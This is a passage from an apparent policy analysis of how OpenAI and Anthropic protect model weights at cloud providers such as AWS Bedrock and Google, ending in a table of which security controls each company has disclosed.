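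These requirements apply to a model's capabilities, so they should also apply when the model runs on another company's machines. An overseer would still need to know how OpenAI meets them at each provider, especially where the provider operates the software that runs the model.

Amazon runs the GPT-5.6 models on AWS with its own software on its own machines. Its promise about operator access suggests that it uses some form of hardware protection, but does not show who holds the keys, because Amazon could make the same promise if its own key service released the keys. A useful question for OpenAI is whether Bedrock can load the weights without permission from a key service that OpenAI controls.

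The arrangement with Google is less clear. Google's data centres ran some of OpenAI's models before the October 2026 deal. The deal lets Google's customers buy the models with money they have committed to its cloud. It also brings the models to Google's Antigravity programming tool and Gemini Agent, according to *OpenAI expands its cloud reach with Google deal* (Fried, 2026).

An analyst told Fried that many of Google's customers want to use OpenAI's models without moving their data. That would fit with Google running the models itself, but Google could also pass requests to machines that OpenAI rents and operates. Fried's article does not establish which arrangement the companies chose or who holds the keys.

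### Disclosure by protection

In the table, "unclear" means the evidence does not settle whether the company has disclosed the protection. The company may well be using it.

| Protection | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Keys released only after attestation | Partly disclosed: a published design, but no confirmation that Claude uses it | Unclear: a related proposal in 2024 |
| Confidential computing | Partly disclosed: the same design | Partly disclosed: Amazon's promise about GPT-5.6 on Bedrock |
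| Limits on outgoing data | Disclosed: preliminary in May 2025, listed again in August 2026 | Partly disclosed: used in research systems on Azure in 2024 |
| Approval by two people | Disclosed: required for employees' access to weights | Partly disclosed: required for stored research models in 2024 |
| Separate credentials for each provider | Unclear: hourly sign-in checks for powerful cloud accounts, which is a different control | Unclear |
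| Central logging | Disclosed: in the May 2025 report and the August 2026 list | Partly disclosed: monitoring required by the 2025 framework |
| Tests at every site | Partly disclosed: tests of its own systems, and a requirement that partners run tests | Partly disclosed: independent audits required by the 2025 framework |
| Equivalent security at providers | Partly disclosed: required of partners, without results for each one | Unclear |
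| Known weaknesses in the controls | Not disclosed for six of the ten controls listed in August 2026 | Unclear |
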